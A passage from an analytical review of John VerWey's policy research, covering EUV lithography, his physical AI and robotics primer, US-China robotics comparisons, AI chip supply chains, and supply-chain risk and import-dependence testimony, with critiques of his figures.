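VerWey's account also includes a counterexample. To join the consortium in 1999, ASML agreed to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. VerWey writes that this guaranteed enough American content to bring the machines under US export controls. Officials wanted the condition to protect American jobs and taxpayers, not to control exports, but it still gave the US government influence decades later.

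To help governments recognise such technologies, he proposed numerical indicators of four qualities: coherence, growth, impact and novelty. A coherent field, for example, would have more than 100 contributors, at least 50 publications a year for five years and over $100 million in total investment. A growing field would double its publications every year for five years.

EUV itself does not pass all of these tests. VerWey dates its first signs of coherence to between 1989 and 1993, when it had only about 15 publications a year. It first exceeded 50 a year in 1998. If output had then doubled every year for five years, it would have reached 1,600 publications in 2003, but the average from 1997 to 2017 was 248. He may have meant that output doubled over the whole period.

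He also did not test the thresholds on technologies that failed, such as the three rival methods that an industry task force ranked above EUV in 1997. If their publication and investment figures looked just as promising, the thresholds would identify active fields but not predict which would succeed.

### Physical AI: what it is and how robots use it

VerWey's most direct work on AI is *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from February 2026. He borrows Nvidia's definition of physical AI as technology that lets machines such as robots and self-driving cars perceive, understand and carry out complex actions in the physical world. For robot statistics, he uses an international robotics association's narrower definition, which leaves out self-driving cars and drones.

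He credits four advances in software. Language models turn a spoken instruction into steps, and models that combine images with text identify the objects involved. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, teaches the robot to move and handle things. Better simulation lets developers do most of this training without a physical robot, which is cheaper and faster.

A robot's hardware consists of a structure, actuators (the motors and gears that move it), a power supply, computers and sensors. A humanoid robot needs at least 20 to 30 actuators and costs $50,000 to $500,000, while an industrial arm needs six or seven motors and costs $20,000 to $150,000.

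Robot makers have no standard list of parts, so suppliers get small orders for many different products. Most suppliers sell mainly to other industries, such as cars and aerospace, and would probably serve those customers first in a shortage. Some parts come from very few companies. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes. Four companies, none American, sell about 75% of industrial robots: ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA, a German company with a Chinese owner.

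### The United States and China in robotics

VerWey compares the two countries on research, patents and investment.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of robotics articles, 2018–2023 | 16% | 28% |
| Average citations per article | about 19 | 10 |
| Share of the technology industry's robotics patent filings, late 2023 | 34% | 24% |
| Companies that received robotics investment in the past decade | 327 | 263 |
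| Share of robotics investment since 2018 | 50% | 24% |

China publishes more articles than the United States, but researchers cite American articles more often. Multiplying each country's number of articles by its average citations per article gives roughly equal totals. No Chinese company is among the ten that publish most, although seven of the ten most productive academic institutions are Chinese.

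The patent and investment figures are weaker. Earlier CSET research found that China's robotics patents had grown much faster than the rest of the world's, but that applicants filed few of them abroad. The examples of leading investment recipients include Skydio, which makes drones, and Megvii, best known for facial recognition, so the investment totals cover more than his definition of a robot does. The publication data also stops in 2023, before companies released many of the robot models he describes.

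China leads more clearly in the use of robots. It installs nearly 290,000 industrial robots a year, more than the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany combined, and has at least twice as many humanoid developers as the United States. VerWey considers the United States strong in AI models and investment, and China strong in manufacturing and installation. Japanese and German companies control many of the critical parts.

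### Drivers, constraints and a template

Better AI, cheaper sensors and expected labour shortages are attracting money to robotics. VerWey describes a possible cycle in which better robots attract investment, investment pays for more and better hardware, and the new robots collect data that improves the AI.

He doubts that it will turn quickly. Motors and batteries improve more slowly than software, and engineers take a long time to find out why a part failed. Training data is expensive and sometimes does not exist. Robots still do poorly with soft materials and with tasks that need a sense of touch, such as threading or inserting a part. These tasks are common in aerospace and defense factories, which make many different products in small numbers, so VerWey wants policymakers to support better touch sensors and real-world data.

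Investors have been more cautious about humanoid robots than the publicity suggests. Over five years, warehouse robotics companies raised $20.5 billion and humanoid companies about $4.6 billion. VerWey writes that it would be "a welcome surprise" if an affordable humanoid outperformed people within ten years.

He warns that market forecasts are speculative, but repeats one that cannot be right. Citing Goldman Sachs, he says the humanoid robot market is worth $6 billion "today" and will reach $38 billion in 2035. Elsewhere he puts total humanoid shipments in the hundreds, and even 1,000 robots at his highest price would be worth only $500 million. The $6 billion figure was probably Goldman's earlier forecast for 2035.

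The primer ends with a template for assessing other technologies, which expands on a method from the RAND Corporation. An analyst first maps the supply chain, then measures each country's research, patents and investment. The analyst next identifies the leading companies and any suppliers the whole industry depends on, and finally looks at obstacles, likely customers and policy options. Unlike the EUV thresholds, the template does not produce a verdict, and its last step has questions but no measurements. It is therefore more useful for organising research than for ranking technologies.

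### The Commerce Department's robotics inquiry

Some of this material reached the government before the primer came out. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, where VerWey had worked, began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. The investigation could lead to tariffs and had to finish by May 2026, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*.

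CSET told the department in its *RFI Response* that estimating demand for robots was "nearly impossible" because companies share little data and use no standard list of parts. It said that Asian and European companies controlled much of the component supply, and it called for more research and better data. It took no position on tariffs. When asked about the effect on American manufacturing jobs, it gave figures on where companies use robots, which did not answer the question.

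The response does not name VerWey. It lists Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Danny Hague as contacts and credits CSET's research and a "forthcoming article" on AI and robotics. Long passages match *Physical AI* almost word for word, and CSET includes the response among VerWey's publications, so he very likely wrote most of the underlying text.

The two documents disagree about why South Korea has the most industrial robots per worker. The response lists government policy among the reasons, along with companies' search for productivity. In the primer, VerWey credits economic need and not "government directives". The difference matters for American policy because the first explanation suggests that government support can speed up the use of robots, while the second gives it little role.

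## Work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and advice to government

VerWey wrote his CSET reports alongside his main job at PNNL, where he advises government agencies. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory and pays Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, to run it. Its staff do research for the department and other agencies, which make the decisions themselves. An agency considering a new export control, for example, might ask the laboratory who makes the product, who buys it and whether a foreign company could supply a replacement.

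Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says VerWey works on supply chain security, investment screening, export controls and the health of the defense industrial base. Little of this work is public. His laboratory profile names no sponsors and lists four publications, all from 2022: an article on AI chips, two reports on research methods and *Betting the House*, on the CHIPS Act.

PNNL appears to do much more work of this kind. Lopez, Pattanayak and Smith (2022), in *Supply Chain Risk Management*, describe a standard format for supply chain data that the laboratory had used in "hundreds of analyses". Lopez and Smith also wrote one of the two methods reports with VerWey.

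### The other AI hardware problem

VerWey (2022), in *The Other Artificial Intelligence Hardware Problem*, argued that AI hardware had a market problem as well as the engineering problems that most discussion covers, because TSMC in Taiwan made all of the most celebrated AI chips. He saw a short-term strategic risk that a disruption in Taiwan could cut off American AI companies, and a long-term risk that promising start-ups could not afford to have their chips made.

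The Semi-Literate newsletter version of *The Other AI Hardware Problem* covers three kinds of chip. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, which suits training a model on data. Engineers can reconfigure field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) after manufacture, which is useful for running a trained model. Application-specific chips (ASICs) run particular algorithms very efficiently but lose value as algorithms change.

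Even Intel, which has its own fabs, depended on TSMC for some AI chips. It bought the AI chip designer Habana Labs for $2 billion in 2019, but Habana had TSMC make its chips because Intel's newest process nodes were years behind schedule.

VerWey also looked at 23 AI chip start-ups. Sixteen had a known manufacturer, and 11 of those used TSMC. The 11 had raised $4.07 billion, or about $370 million each, while three customers of the American foundry GlobalFoundries had raised about $167 million each. VerWey called TSMC a "kingmaker", but start-ups may have used TSMC because they had raised more money and could better afford it. Seven of the 11 also used older nodes that other foundries offered. They were not competing for TSMC's scarcest capacity, which weakens the case that it held back innovation.

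His claim that American AI chip start-ups did not appeal to private investors is also doubtful. He counted about 225 AI chip start-ups worldwide, with more in the United States than anywhere else, and they had raised $20.8 billion. His evidence that investors neglected them was a DARPA remark about the years 2012 to 2017 and the start-ups' share of AI venture capital deals, which was only 3% but was based on the number of deals, not their size.

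According to VerWey, people overlooked these risks because better algorithms had made up for slower progress in hardware. But one of his examples shows that AI developers also relied heavily on buying more chips. Between December 2018 and July 2020, the time needed to train a model on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, fell about eightfold, from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds. The number of chips used rose more than sixfold, from 640 to 4,096, and accounted for most of the gain. This strengthens his argument that the supply of chips matters.

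The newsletter version makes no policy proposals. Its argument implies that the United States would need more advanced fabs at home or in other friendly countries, because a better chip design does not remove the risk if the same few companies have to make the chips. The Department of Energy sponsored *The Other Artificial Intelligence Hardware Problem*, but VerWey wrote in the newsletter that the views were his own.

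### AI chips since 2022

The point about investors is now the most outdated. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes "vast amounts of venture funding" for start-ups that make AI chips. It also says that Nvidia's GPUs provide much of the computing power in AI data centres, so the market depends heavily on one designer as well as one manufacturer.

Hardware no longer seems to lag either. Chen, Cong and colleagues write in *AI+HW 2035* (2026) that AI and hardware are both "advancing at unprecedented rates", though this is a general judgement rather than a measurement.

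The strategic risk has changed less. TSMC's first Arizona fab gives the United States some advanced capacity but does not reduce its dependence on TSMC itself.

In May 2025, VerWey moderated a panel on chips for large AI systems at a summit in Washington. The speakers discussed why it is hard to move inventions from the laboratory to the fab, according to PNNL's *VerWey Selected to Moderate Panel at SCSP AI+ Compute & Connectivity Summit* (2025).

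### Mapping a supply chain and scoring its risks

The two methods reports are *Open Source Intelligence for Emerging Technology Analysis*, which VerWey wrote with A.R. Melville and N. Farouq, and *Supply Chain Risk Management: Risk Evaluation*, which he wrote with three other colleagues. Open-source intelligence is analysis based on publicly available information. He described methods for both subjects in his June 2022 testimony, printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Competition in Global Supply Chains* (2022).

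He explained the basic difficulty with the example of an aircraft. Its manufacturer buys avionics from one company, which buys electronic assemblies from another, which buys chips and circuit boards from others. Manufacturers often know little about the companies further back in the chain, which make production equipment or supply raw materials.

The supply chain for a new technology is even harder to map because some suppliers may not exist yet. VerWey recommended drawing up a likely list of parts and materials by studying academic papers, patents and technical standards, and by talking to companies. An analyst can then look for companies that make each item. VerWey faced the same problem in *Physical AI* because robot makers have no standard parts list.

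An analyst can assess risk by measuring how concentrated each stage of production is. One common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of all market shares and has a maximum of 10,000. China made 80% of the world's battery cells, for example, so its share alone contributes 80², or 6,400.

The analyst then rates each threat's likelihood and impact and combines the two into a risk score. Officials decide whether to accept, reject, share, transfer or reduce the highest-scoring risks. VerWey took the scoring from a Department of Homeland Security working group on information technology. The scoring works best for frequent problems such as counterfeit parts. For a rare event such as a blockade of Taiwan, the likelihood is mostly guesswork, so the score looks more precise than it is.

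### How much the United States depends on China

VerWey's main evidence in the testimony was his calculation of China's share of American imports in 22 industries. He took them from a list of 27 that the Treasury had linked to critical technologies for CFIUS reviews, a process he knew from USTR, and left out the five without trade data.

| Imports | China's share, 2017 | China's share, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
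| Computers | 66% | 61% |
| Telephone equipment | 75% | 57% |
| Broadcast and wireless equipment | 63% | 55% |
| Storage batteries | 30% | 40% |
| Semiconductors | 11% | 5% |
| Aircraft | 0% | 0% |
| All 22 industries | 40% | 36% |

He told the commissioners that China supplied over a third of American imports of critical technology goods. The figure is correct for his list but easy to misread. In 2021, China's share was above the overall share in only the first four industries in the table, so the result mostly reflects computers and phones.

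The calculation also has a weakness that VerWey had pointed out at the USITC. Import figures count the full value of a phone assembled in China as Chinese, even if most of that value comes from elsewhere. They also do not count Chinese parts in goods from other countries as Chinese.

More detailed tariff codes showed a clearer problem in batteries. Imports of lithium-ion batteries from China rose from $1 billion in 2017 to $4.2 billion in 2021, and China's share of imports rose from 43% to 56%. ITIF's *Comments to the US International Trade Commission Regarding the Economic Impact* (2026) uses a similar measure, classing the United States as highly dependent on China for a product if at least 50% of imports come from there. Of 4,730 product categories, 474 met that threshold, and lithium-ion batteries, at 56%, would have too.

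VerWey argued that even this understated the dependence, because China also dominated earlier stages of battery production. It mined 82% of the world's graphite, refined 95% of the high-purity manganese sulfate and made 84% of the anode materials. An American battery plant might therefore still need Chinese materials, much as an American fab may need to have its chips packaged in Asia.

### Three suppliers and half of demand

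VerWey proposed that the target for every stage of a critical supply chain should be at least three manufacturers in the United States or friendly countries that could together meet 50% of current and expected American demand. He took these "notional" numbers from a Department of Energy report on the electric grid and did not explain why they would suit other industries.

The target works poorly for advanced chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all based in the United States or friendly countries, so together they could meet the target even if most AI chips came from Taiwan. VerWey had described that risk five months earlier. A limit on the share of any one company or country would address it better.

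He was more careful about the cost of reducing dependence on China, which did 58% of the rare-earth mining for magnets and made 92% of magnet alloys. New offshore wind farms could create demand for American magnets, but turbine parts are getting too big for roads and railways. Moving them by sea requires ships that comply with the Jones Act, which reserves cargo between American ports for American vessels. Investors had little reason to build those ships while demand for offshore wind was uncertain.

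VerWey also looked for investments that would help several industries at once. He suggested refining more copper in the United States for batteries, chips and medicines. The case for chips is weak, because the shortages he cited were in making very fine copper circuits and copper-bonded substrates, and more refined copper would not enable American companies to make either.

### Did the Commission follow his advice?

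According to PNNL's *VerWey Briefs U.S. Congressional Commission on Supply Chain Security and Resilience* (2022), VerWey wanted agencies to use common definitions and methods, involve more of the government in supply chain work, look for shared weaknesses and keep their information up to date. He suggested a new supply chain office or a permanent interagency committee. He also wanted the USITC, his former employer, to investigate American dependence on imports of critical technologies.

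The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made two similar recommendations that November in *U.S. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Resilience* (2022). It asked Congress to create an office for economic and security preparedness, with a unit to map critical supply chains continuously. It also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a database of every industry's dependence on imports.

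The database would improve on VerWey's calculation. He had compared imports from China only with other imports, so a product that the United States makes almost entirely at home could still show a Chinese share of 100% if the few imports all came from China. The Commission wanted to include American production and exports as well.

It is unclear whether VerWey influenced either recommendation. Neither mentions him, and the idea of a mapping office was not unique to him. The Commission cited a paper by one of its own members, Derek Scissors, when discussing the lack of data.

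Better information was still needed after the hearing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes a later proposal to require Commerce's Supply Chain Center to report every year on American dependence on China for critical goods.

### China's own export controls

In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and permanent magnets to the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) describes a threat to American car production and defense programs, and blames Washington for failing to prepare despite 15 years of warnings. VerWey had chosen a good example in magnets, although he relied on Energy Department figures and was far from the first to raise the problem.

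He has since written about the subject more directly. The National Bureau of Asian Research lists two of his papers. *Charting China's Export Controls* covers the controls' likely effects on critical American supply chains, and *Critical Technology Supply Chains in the Asia-Pacific* covers how the United States could diversify. The first reverses the question he asked in 2019, which was how much American export controls could hurt China.

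### Chips for the Defense Department

In June 2023, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced VerWey's appointment to a National Academies committee on partnerships between the Defense Department and chip companies. The committee had to compare ways for the government and companies to work together so that the department could rely on chips made in the United States.

The department has little power as a customer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explained in 2022 that it needs small batches, often of older chips, and that its orders are a tiny fraction of commercial demand. Since the 1990s the department had bought sensitive chips from accredited suppliers through its Trusted Foundry program. More recently it had moved towards treating every chip as unsafe until tests showed otherwise. The newer approach could widen its choice of suppliers, but it would not make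 small orders more attractive to them.

The National Academies published the committee's report, *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense*, in 2024. VerWey was one of 11 members. The others included Mark Bohr, who had helped develop 20 generations of Intel's manufacturing technology; the economist Kenneth Flamm; and Kathleen Kingscott, who had led IBM's policy work on the Trusted Foundry program. According to the members' biographies, only VerWey had worked at the USITC or USTR.

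The committee's 11 members had to reach a consensus, so its findings are not evidence of VerWey's personal views. Several members had ties to companies with an interest in chip policy, including Om Nalamasu, chief technology officer of Applied Materials, which sells machines to fabs. The report has an appendix on conflicts of interest that the National Academies considered unavoidable.
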